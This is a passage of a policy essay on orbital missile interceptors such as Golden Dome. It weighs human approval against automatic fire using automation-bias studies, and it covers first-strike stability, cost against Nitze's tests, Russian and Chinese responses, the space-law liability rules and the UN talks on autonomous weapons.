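A different crew might have held fire. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat. One advantage of people over shared software is that their errors vary. That variation did not prevent the shootdown, because the frigate's captain assumed that the Vincennes crew knew something he did not. He also had very little time to object.

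The disaster shows that a person who authorises a mistaken shot may not be punished for it. The Navy did not discipline Rogers, who had approved the firing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### How people treat automated advice

The Vincennes crew distrusted or failed to read correct information from their computer, while crews in the 2003 Patriot shootings trusted software that was wrong. Psychologists have studied this misplaced trust in experiments and call it automation bias.

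Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the best-known experiments on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events on the gauges and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

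When the aid failed to flag a real event, students who relied on it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that conflicted with the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. They could have caught all of these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. In a related study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it was running normally. Most of them later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there.

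A human check that weak adds little. Suppose officers approved 95% of correct alarms and, like the students, 65% of false ones. Their approval would multiply the odds that an alarm was correct by about 1.5 (95% divided by 65%). If 9% of peacetime alarms were correct, about 13% of the approved ones would be. An independent sensor as good as the hypothetical software would multiply the odds by 990. The 65% comes from students and engine gauges, so it doesn't predict how a trained crew would perform, but a crew would have to do far better than that to justify taking 30 seconds.

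Adding a second person may not help much. In another of their simulator experiments, Skitka and her colleagues found that crews of two followed wrong advice, and missed events the aid had missed, as often as people working alone. The "two men in a can" that Wald described, according to Defense One, may therefore be no more reliable than one. Training that warned people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events. Holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error, which is a practical reason to settle responsibility beforehand.

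Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave students a main task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. A crew that treated peacetime launch alarms this way would ignore about nine in ten of them, including, on average, nine in ten alarms for real attacks. So in a quiet year an officer might approve almost nothing, even though the same officer might approve nearly anything in a crisis.

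Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. Choosing and training crews carefully might therefore help, but the study tested ordinary adults who were not defending against a missile.

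### A hurried approval or a rule made in advance

This evidence supports the reply that a hurried approval can be worse than a well-made rule. The approval takes time whether or not it catches anything, and it can make people less careful. Engineers may accept a weaker classifier because an officer will check it, and the officer may approve its advice because she assumes the engineers tested it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece mainly about cyber attacks, warns that a human presence can become "a fiction we maintain". Officials could also use the approval to reassure the public about a system that nobody really controls.

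A different weakness of rules is that software applies a bad one the same way every time. Suppose the Pentagon required human approval to fire at a single launch, where the number of targets is no problem, but allowed automatic fire when at least five long-range missiles rose within a minute. The rule would assume that five harmless missiles hardly ever rise together. In August 1991, a Soviet submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in an exercise, about 14 seconds apart, so five went up in under a minute. The rule would have allowed automatic fire at them unless it also required a check for advance notice.

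Someone who knew of that exercise could have prevented the mistake, but only by entering the information before the first launch. Supplying such information in advance is probably the most useful job for people in a boost-phase defence. A duty officer could keep a current list of expected tests, satellite launches and exercises, and forbid automatic fire in places where something unusual was happening. She would have hours to check a report that a Chinese company was preparing to launch a satellite, compared with seconds once the launch had begun. After an interceptor was released, a second officer could use its flight time to order it to miss.

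Her list would never be complete, and a country preparing an attack might supply false entries. She would also have to keep at it through years in which almost nothing happened, and people do that kind of work badly. But a commander could test for those failings in peacetime, for instance by slipping an unannounced launch or a false notice into an exercise and counting how many crews noticed.

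## Whether orbital interceptors make nuclear war more or less likely

The Pentagon can test its own crews in exercises, but it has no such test for how the Russian and Chinese governments would react to thousands of interceptors passing overhead. Predictions therefore depend on reasoning about the two governments' incentives and on what they have said and built so far.

### What a defence is worth after a first strike

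If both sides in a crisis could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability known as second-strike capability, neither gains by striking first. Analysts call this condition crisis stability.

A missile defence can weaken nuclear deterrence. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 300 warheads, each on its own missile, and its rival's defence stops 80% of incoming missiles, up to a maximum of 50.

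| Illustrative case | Warheads that land without the defence | Warheads that land with it |
|---|---|---|
| The country fires first, with all 300 | 300 | 250 |
| The rival strikes first and destroys 90%, and the country fires the remaining 30 | 30 | 6 |

The defence prevents a sixth of the damage if the adversary launches its full arsenal, but four-fifths if the adversary can launch only what is left after a first strike. The defence is therefore worth most to the side that strikes first.

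The argument that the defence encourages a first strike depends on how leaders weigh damage. Without the defence, striking first reduces the number of warheads that hit the attacker from 300 to 30, a difference of 270. With it, the number falls from 250 to 6, a difference of 244. If every warhead counted equally, the defence would therefore slightly reduce the gain from striking first. The argument works only if a leader would risk some low level of retaliation, so that the difference between 30 and 6 matters more than the difference between 300 and 250. Many strategists believe this, but the prospect of losing even one city might deter any sane president.

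The weaker country has three ways to restore its 30 warheads. It could expand its arsenal to 800 warheads, so that 80 would survive and 30 would get past the defence. It could hide its missiles better, so that a first strike destroyed about 73% of them instead of 90%. Or it could prepare to launch on warning, before the attack arrived. This last option costs little but is by far the most dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war.

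Orbital interceptors would be especially effective against a damaged missile force. A constellation built to stop ten missiles at a time could stop only ten of 300 launched together. But if 30 missiles survived a first strike that broke communications, they might be launched in small groups several minutes apart. The satellites' motion would bring new interceptors within reach between launches, so the same constellation could in principle stop all 30.

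The next table applies the invented percentages to larger forces.

| Warheads | Survive a first strike (10%) | Land despite the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 600, roughly China's present total | 60 | 12 |
| 1,000, the Pentagon's projection for China in 2030 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,700, roughly Russia's deployed strategic warheads | 170 | 120 |

Russia would have little to fear from such a defence. China has more reason to worry, but could largely solve the problem by completing the build-up that the Pentagon already expects. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a first strike would destroy 90% of the opponent's warheads. If it destroyed only half of a 300-warhead force, 100 warheads would still land. American planners could reasonably doubt that they would ever find 90% of an opponent's mobile missiles and submarines, but Chinese planners cannot safely assume that the Americans would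 fail.

### The replies

Supporters of Golden Dome answer that nobody in Washington is planning a first strike, and that a limited shield stops the small coercive attacks Peters describes. CBO's analysis partly supports this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO judged that its notional system could fully engage a North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one, but that a full-scale attack would overwhelm it. CBO added that the shield might therefore encourage an enemy to launch a larger attack, and called the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how adversaries perceive the defence and respond to it.

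As supporters say, the United States would still face the threat of retaliation from Russia's present force even with the shield, but the fear is that the shield could stop retaliation by a force already damaged by a first strike.

Another reply dates from the Reagan years, when the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued that an imperfect defence could still deter an attack by protecting American nuclear forces as well as people. An enemy would gain less from striking those forces, and a president would have less reason to launch them before they were destroyed. This is a sound argument for defending missile silos with interceptors based nearby, which do not protect cities and so leave an opponent able to retaliate against them. It is a weaker argument for boost-phase interceptors in orbit, which would have to fire before anyone knew whether a missile was heading for a silo or a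 city.

### Nitze's two tests

In a speech on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to the Reagan administration, set two conditions for a stabilising defence (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The defence had to be survivable, because otherwise it would be one of the "tempting targets for a first strike". It also had to be cheap enough to expand that the other side had no incentive to add missiles. This second condition, "cost-effective at the margin", meant that the Soviets would have to spend more to overwhelm the defence than the United States spent to maintain it (press clipping, Reagan Library, 2025).

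According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze still recommended a robust missile defence research programme, along with both tests, after Reagan left office.

A large constellation would survive an attack better than a few expensive battle stations, since destroying ten of 7,800 satellites hardly reduces the total. But only the satellites near the launch site can intercept a given launch. If CBO's constellation can engage ten missiles at once, an attacker that destroyed about ten interceptors at the right moment could open a gap lasting a few minutes. The interceptors could shoot at the rising anti-satellite weapons, but each one that did so would be unavailable for the missiles that followed. The constellation would therefore probably survive an attack with ordinary anti-satellite weapons, but might not stop missiles launched through the gap.

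CBO assumes that each satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years. If defending against ten missiles launched at once requires 7,800 satellites, and the number grows in proportion, each additional missile requires 780 more, which would cost about $17 billion to buy. Dividing the interceptor layer's full 20-year cost of $743 billion by ten gives about $74 billion per missile. Suppose an extra missile and its launcher cost the opponent $200 million. The defender would then spend more than 80 times as much on the satellites alone, and would have to replace them every five years.

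Advocates have reached the opposite result using different assumptions. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin against the Soviet SS-18. They assumed that interceptors had about 600 seconds before the missile finished releasing its warheads. Using data on a space rocket derived from the SS-18, Stein and colleagues estimated that the missile's motors burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. If interceptors were released 30 seconds after the missile's launch and had to hit it by about 250 seconds instead of 600, the constellation would need to be nearly seven times as large.

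Even today, the answer depends on the missile. The $4 billion constellation that Stein and colleagues describe for Russia's Sarmat covers 34 launchers, at about $120 million each. That might pass Nitze's test, because a Sarmat is very large and carries many warheads. But that figure assumes their best-case interceptor price. Their mass and launch-price figures imply roughly 930 satellites, which at CBO's price would cost about $600 million per missile. Nitze's test also applies to the next missile an opponent chooses to add. Russia could add fast-burning missiles instead of more Sarmats, and the defence does much worse against those.

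Supporters made two replies in the 1980s that remain somewhat persuasive. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that countermeasures would cost more than critics claimed, and that costs change with technology. A rich country can also accept an unfavourable cost ratio against a poor one. Washington might choose to spend $17 billion for every missile North Korea adds, but it could not keep that up against China.

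Guetlein's condition for production, that the interceptors prove affordable, protects taxpayers but may not prevent an arms race, which was the purpose of Nitze's condition. A defence could fit the Pentagon's budget and still cost so much more than an opponent's missiles that it encouraged the opponent to build more.

### A mistaken shot in a crisis

The first-strike problem would exist even if an officer approved every shot. Automation adds the danger of a wrongful engagement that no one in authority wanted.

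The worst case might be an American interceptor destroying a rocket that carries a replacement for a missile-warning satellite. A government that had just lost one, perhaps to an ordinary malfunction, would hurry to launch another. Losing both the satellite and its replacement would look much like the start of an attack in which the United States disables its opponent's warning satellites before firing.

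If an interceptor fired automatically because its software misjudged a launch, the United States could explain that nobody had ordered the shot. Even if true, this might not reassure the other government, because the software could misjudge the next launch in the same way. Switching off automatic fire would be more reassuring, but the United States would lose coverage when it thought an attack most likely. It could instead exclude one launch site from automatic fire for a few days. That would give up less protection, and the other government could check the exclusion by launching from the site again.

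A wrongful engagement need not lead to war. In September 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard, but neither superpower attacked the other. An unmanned rocket would be a smaller loss. However, the airliner's destruction gave American commanders no information about whether missiles were on their way, whereas the destruction of a rocket from orbit might lead a government to think it had only minutes left to use its own missiles.

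### Not knowing whether the system is switched on

An opponent could not see which level of automation American operators had chosen. Satellites can photograph bombers being loaded or submarines leaving port, but not a change in software permissions. Yet that change may close gaps in the interceptors' coverage of launch sites caused by waiting for an officer to authorise a shot.

A cautious Chinese planner would therefore assume that the interceptors were always set to fire automatically. China would size its forces to face a fully automatic system, and the United States would get little diplomatic credit for keeping a person in control in peacetime. A less cautious planner might look for indirect signs, such as a burst of radio traffic to the satellites, and could easily mistake a routine software update for preparation for war.

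A public statement that automatic fire was on would warn other countries to postpone space launches, which would make wrongful engagements less likely. But it would also sound like a threat, and an opponent might not believe a later statement that automatic fire was off. Cutting communications would not remove the opponent's doubt either. In CBO's notional design, the layers of the defence can operate independently, so interceptors that had lost contact with the ground might still be able to fire.

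### Interceptors as targets

An opponent that feared the constellation would have reason to attack it early, before the satellites could affect the rest of the conflict. Destroying unmanned satellites kills nobody, so the opponent's leaders might consider it a moderate step. But the United States might take the loss of interceptors over a missile base as a sign that missiles would follow within minutes.

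A weapon launched from the ground could reach interceptors at an altitude of 300 km in a few minutes. In the 1980s Velikhov and his colleagues suggested giving such weapons a very short burn, like that of the American Sprint interceptor, so that they would be hard to stop. If operators had only those minutes to decide whether to use the interceptors or lose them, they would have another reason to want automatic fire.

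Lasers allow a more ambiguous attack. Stein and colleagues report that Russia built its Peresvet laser to dazzle satellites that might find its mobile missiles, and had deployed it with at least five missile divisions by 2019. If Russia used the laser in a crisis to hide those missiles from American cameras, it might also blind sensors that guide the interceptors. American officers could see this as an attack on their defences even if the Russian commander intended only to protect his retaliatory force.

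North Korea might gain the most from an attack in orbit, because it has too few missiles to overwhelm a large constellation. In February 2026 its ruling party named "special assets for attacking adversary satellites" among its military goals. Stein and colleagues suspect this could mean a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, since hitting a satellite directly takes sensors that North Korea may lack. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage satellites within its line of sight at once, and others gradually as they passed through the radiation it left behind. Chinese and Russian satellites would suffer too, which should discourage both countries from using such a weapon except in a desperate war.

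### Interceptors as anti-satellite weapons

A homing vehicle that can hit an accelerating missile could probably hit a satellite more easily, because the satellite's orbit is known in advance and the interceptor's operator can wait hours for a convenient pass. Interceptors could therefore threaten satellites even if critics are right that they would make a poor missile defence. Stopping one missile takes over a thousand interceptor satellites because the country launching it chooses the time and place. A few dozen interceptors would be almost useless for that, but they could threaten many satellites in low orbit. The constellation would endanger other countries' satellites years before it could defend against missiles.

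Interceptors might also be able to reach satellites in much higher orbits. By standard orbital mechanics, an interceptor orbiting at 300 km needs to add about 2.4 km/s to reach geostationary altitude, where many communications and warning satellites operate. The climb takes a little over five hours. The lightest interceptor in Wright's evenly spaced constellation can add 4.4 km/s. An ordinary boost-phase interceptor might still fail, because its homing vehicle would need batteries and sensors suited to a longer flight, but an opponent could not tell from the ground whether an interceptor in orbit had them.

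The United States made such suspicions more plausible in September 2026, when it acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said on 14 September that the country "has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) says this suggests that the Pentagon might disable foreign satellites that were helping an enemy's forces, as well as defend US satellites.

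Neither man said what the weapons were. Khaleej Times' *US confirms weapons deployed in orbit; China warns against space 'battlefield'* (2026) quotes a Space Force statement that space control uses "kinetic and non-kinetic means" and can serve offensive and defensive purposes. That describes a whole category of operations, including jamming, so it does not establish that any weapon now in orbit works by collision. No public information connects the weapons with Golden Dome, and the Space Force's definition of space control does not include missile defence.

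After the United States confirmed that it had put weapons in orbit, China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop expanding its military deployment in space, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that space should be free of any weapons, according to MundoNow's *US Confirms Space Weapons Deployment as China and Russia Respond* (2026). Both governments have tested weapons that can destroy satellites, so neither objects in principle to having them. But the United States kept its weapons secret after putting them in orbit, which will make it harder to persuade either government that a future interceptor is only for use against missiles.

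### When software on both sides reacts

Other countries may automate their own responses. Suppose that Chinese software detects several American interceptors changing orbit and switches on lasers to protect nearby satellites. American software classifies the resulting loss of sensor data as preparation for an attack and moves more interceptors into position, which the Chinese software also detects. Both programs are working as designed, but within minutes each government sees what looks like an enemy preparing for war.

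A simple model shows why neither side could rule out an escalating exchange by testing its own software. Let a be the average number of American responses to each Chinese action, and b the average number of Chinese responses to each American one. If a × b is below 1, the exchange dies out. With both at 0.5, one initial action leads on average to two actions in all, including the first. With both at 0.9, the total is ten. If an update raises a to 1.2 while b stays at 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the exchange grows until someone intervenes or the weapons run out. American engineers could measure a in a simulator, but they would have to guess b and would not know when it changed.

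Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and back up again in roughly half an hour. The exchanges cancelled many of the trades afterwards, but nobody could undo the destruction of a satellite. It is not publicly known whether Russia or China has automated its responses in space to this degree, so the danger is speculative for now. Requiring a person to approve any irreversible step would greatly reduce the danger, but boost-phase interception is the step that leaves the least time for approval.

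### How automation could slow a crisis down

The argument that orbital interceptors make nuclear war less likely deserves equal weight. When a warning system reports incoming missiles, a president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. The claim that a shield would give her more time is strongest in this situation, because reliable automatic interceptors would engage the incoming missiles immediately and she could see how many they stopped before deciding.

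Suppose satellites report five missiles, as they did to Petrov in 1983, and each has an 80% chance of being stopped, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is about one in three, and on average one does. That is still terrible, but five missiles could not have disarmed the United States anyway, and a president who expects four of them to fail has less reason to hurry. If the warning is false, the interceptors will find nothing to hit, and their sensors would supply evidence that the missiles did not exist. However, Russia might detect the interceptors' rockets burning and be unsure what they were for.

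Automatic fire would help in another way if the attack were aimed at the national leadership. Leaders who expect to die in the first few minutes have reason to launch early or to let subordinates launch without them. A defence that did not need the president's permission to fire could protect her long enough for her to delay deciding whether to launch.

Interceptors could let an American president delay a nuclear launch only if she trusted them, and that trust would be hard to earn before their first real battle. If they then failed completely, she would have been wrong to wait. They would also help little against a warning of hundreds of missiles, which is when the pressure to launch is greatest. More troublingly, the same defence would give a Chinese leader more reason to fire before losing his missiles. Whether nuclear war became less likely overall would depend on which government was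 closer to launching, and that could differ from one crisis to the next.

### Russian and Chinese responses since January 2025

Russia and China have both objected to Golden Dome. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, they called it "deeply destabilizing", criticised the plan for interceptors in orbit and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month, China's foreign ministry urged Washington to abandon the project. The Kremlin was milder at first. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called missile defence a sovereign matter for the United States but said it made renewed talks necessary.

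In the projection that the Atlantic Council cited for North Korea, the Defense Intelligence Agency also expects China's arsenal to grow from about 400 intercontinental missiles in 2025 to about 700 in 2035, and Russia's from about 350 to about 400. The agency published those figures less than four months after Trump's order, to explain Golden Dome's purpose, so they are very unlikely to reflect Chinese or Russian reactions to it.

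Comparing each development since January 2025 with its first public sign is a better test of how much to blame on the programme.

| Development | Event since January 2025 | First public sign |
|---|---|---|
| China's growth towards 1,000 warheads | The Pentagon repeated the projection in December 2025 | A Pentagon projection in 2021 |
| China's new silo fields | China paraded the DF-31BJ, a missile probably meant for them, in September 2025 | Analysts found the silos in 2021 |
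| Russia's Sarmat missile | Second successful test in May 2026 | Putin's speech of March 2018 |
| Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo | Putin announced successful tests in October 2025 | The same speech |
| Russia's work on a nuclear weapon for orbit | American officials continue to describe an active programme | American accusations in February 2024 |

All of these items predate Golden Dome. The Pentagon's projection is especially informative because it has barely changed. Under Joe Biden it was at least 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, and *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports much the same figure from the 2025 assessment. If China had sped up its build-up because of Trump's order, American intelligence had not detected it by then. The DF-61, another missile in the 2025 parade, may carry a separate bus for each warhead,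 which would help against interceptors, but China showed it only seven months after the order, too soon to have designed it in response.

Golden Dome did not cause the Russian and Chinese build-ups so far, but missile defence in general may have contributed to them. When Putin presented the Sarmat missile and the nuclear-powered weapons in 2018, he called them an answer to American defences built after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China's motives are less clear. Fear of American missile defence is one plausible reason for its new silos, along with rivalry over Taiwan, fear of accurate American missiles and Xi Jinping's wish for great-power status.

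Governments' warnings are also an uncertain guide to what they will do. In a private note dictated in February 1985 and reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, said the Soviets were doing all they could to argue that Reagan's programme would force them to build more intercontinental missiles. Six years later, while the United States was still working on Brilliant Pebbles, they signed the START treaty, which cut those missiles. The threat had been partly a bargaining position. The Soviets may also not have carried it out because the shield was never built and their economy was failing. Neither condition can safely be assumed for China.

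A Russian or Chinese response to Golden Dome would take years to appear. Planners in both countries do not yet know whether the Pentagon will deploy interceptors. They would have reason to study fast-burning missiles and anti-satellite weapons now and delay large purchases until they know what they are facing.

### The end of New START

No treaty has capped American and Russian nuclear forces since New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

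In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space, which are part of Golden Dome, could undo Russia's efforts to preserve the limits. This warning is the most direct official link between the interceptors and the size of Russia's arsenal.

Washington let the treaty lapse for other reasons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said arms control without China was impossible, and that Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia's envoy in Geneva instead blamed an American wish to be free to expand its nuclear forces quickly, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither explanation mentions missile defence, so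 Golden Dome probably did not end the treaty, but it may be an obstacle to the next one.

Without limits, an opponent has more ways to respond to a shield. Both countries could put more warheads on missiles they already have, which is quicker than building new ones. An interceptor that hits one of these missiles during boost would destroy more warheads, but each missile that gets through would do more damage. If the six missiles that got through in the first-strike example carried three warheads each, 18 warheads would land. Adding missiles would use up more interceptors than adding warheads, and the cap of 700 missiles and bombers no longer applies either.

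Talks have been slow to start. The day after the treaty expired, Peskov said both sides saw a need to negotiate as soon as possible, and that Russia would accept only a formal extension of the limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Nearly eight months later, he said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

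Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

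## Which laws and agreements apply, and which could be verified

No treaty in force stops the United States from putting conventional interceptors in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, forbids countries to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. This ban does not cover interceptors that destroy their targets by collision, but it does cover the orbital nuclear weapon that American officials accuse Russia of developing, which might be used against such interceptors.

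The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences, is no longer in force. In 1985 Reagan administration officials claimed that the treaty allowed them to develop and test space-based systems using new technologies such as lasers. Many senators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

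The general law on the use of force still applies to each shot. Under the United Nations Charter, a country may defend itself against an armed attack, and this would include destroying a missile on its way to an American city. Destroying another country's satellite launcher in peacetime would probably be unlawful, and lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake would excuse it.

### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

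Russia and China proposed a draft treaty in 2008, revised in 2014, that would forbid countries to place any weapon in space or to use force against objects there. It defines a weapon in space as an object built or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground, so it would clearly cover orbital interceptors.

American officials object that the draft leaves verification to a possible later protocol and would not stop anyone from developing, testing or stockpiling anti-satellite weapons on the ground. Both objections are sound. The United States would have to give up the interceptors, while Russia and China could keep the weapons best suited to destroying them. But the United States has not proposed a verifiable ban on weapons in orbit either. Its 2022 pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles covers only missiles fired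 at satellites from below.

The two sides blocked each other's proposals again in 2024. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A month later, a Russian resolution against all weapons in space failed when the United States and six other members voted against it.

### Who pays for a falling warhead

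A boost-phase hit would probably leave the warhead intact, and Wright points out that the warhead could still explode where it lands. Stein and colleagues call this the "shortfall" problem and warn that the warhead could land on a populated area in an allied country. The shortest path from Pyongyang to Washington, D.C., crosses north-eastern China, eastern Russia and Canada, so intercepting a missile on that path could kill people in any of those countries.

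Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it was not at fault. A space-based interceptor is clearly a space object, but a ballistic missile may not be, because the convention does not fully define the term and many lawyers exclude missiles that never enter orbit.

If a North Korean warhead fell on Canada after an American interception, and the missile counted as a space object, the Liability Convention would make both North Korea and the United States liable for the damage. Canada could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost according to fault. North Korea should bear nearly all of it, but Canada would be far more likely to collect from the United States.

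If the missile does not count as a space object, the American interceptor is the only one involved. Canada would have to show that the interceptor caused the damage, even though North Korea built, armed and launched the warhead. The United States could not escape liability by blaming North Korea, because the convention excuses a state only when the claimant contributed to the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. The United States could argue that the convention does not apply in war, but lawyers have not settled that question.

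Compensation would matter little after a nuclear explosion, so it is more useful for allies to ask whether they have any say beforehand. Boost-phase defence shifts some of the danger from the country under attack to countries beneath the missile's path. This gives Canada good reason to ask where warheads would fall and who approved the rules.

### Who pays for a civilian rocket

The claimant's position is weaker if an interceptor mistakenly destroys a satellite launcher. The convention treats the launcher as a space object, but the claimant must prove fault for damage in flight, and the convention does not define fault. If the software had passed its tests and followed approved rules, Washington could argue that nobody was to blame, and the evidence against that would be in classified American logs. *Decisions without deciders* recommends recording what the system observed, its options and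 its software version. These records would be valuable evidence if the United States released them.

The convention is also hard to enforce. If diplomacy fails, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. In 1978 a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

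Sums this small would not deter anyone from deploying a system that costs at least $185 billion. But the United States could promise in advance to pay for any civilian rocket it destroyed by mistake, without requiring proof of fault. The promise would cost little and would avoid a dispute over secret logs while both governments were trying to calm a crisis.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

International talks in Geneva could eventually limit how interceptors fire. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, as its chair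 reported in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries backed the move towards regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

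Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". That is formally true, but the parties decide by consensus, so any of the three opponents can block such an instrument. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each country should decide how to exercise human control.

### Whether the proposed text covers interceptors

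Drafts from the talks on "lethal" autonomous weapons suggest that the term could cover a weapon aimed at missiles with nobody aboard. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December 2025, describes systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under that draft, a system could count even if its users employed it only to destroy objects.

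Governments argued about the definition again in their last week of drafting. The chair proposed adding "lethal force" to satisfy countries that wanted a narrower definition, and Panama objected that humanitarian law does not define the term, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In a later United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the understanding that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose or primary function. An interceptor that can destroy a missile could also destroy a crewed rocket, so it would probably meet the definition even if the Pentagon intended it only for missile defence.

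A weapon system that divides fire control among several satellites would probably still fall within the definition, because the chair's proposed wording required only that the weapons and other components "operate together".

A person's part in choosing the target matters more. *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. An officer who approves a shot at a particular missile has selected the target, but a commander who authorises fire at anything rising from a certain silo field has only defined a category, and on the chair's reading the software still selects the target.

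It is less clear whether the draft would cover a system with Guetlein's adjustable setting. The draft's test is what a system can do, which suggests that this one would be covered even while a person approved every shot, much as Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of any system with an autonomous mode. But the draft also excludes cases in which people determine the specific target, which could exempt the same system in peacetime.

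Missile defence might still get an exemption. Czechia warned that the definition should not automatically include systems that must respond quickly to incoming objects, such as air and missile defences. The December draft left room to exclude certain types of system later. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty, is less worried about weapons aimed at missiles than about those aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

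The ICRC argues that a missile is very unlikely to become a civilian object before the weapon strikes, unlike a civilian bus that an army has borrowed. This is a good reason to treat missiles differently once the system has identified them correctly, but it does little to protect a satellite launcher that the software has mistaken for a missile.

If the rules did apply, several would suit orbital interceptors well. The December draft called for limits on target types, area, duration and the number of automatic engagements. Either people would have to be able to switch the weapon off in time, or the weapon would have to be able to disable itself. The system would not be allowed to significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention.

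Those rules would still allow people to give permission in advance. Türkiye stated that human control need not be constant and that a system may act by itself within limits a person has authorised. It also said that nothing in the text should require countries to share source code or training data. The December draft left governments to investigate their own incidents, so a foreign country whose rocket had been destroyed would have no right to inspect the software.

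The elements are also based mainly on humanitarian law, which governs how countries fight once an armed conflict exists, so they would do little to settle whether the United States could fire at an unidentified rocket in peacetime.

### AI and nuclear command

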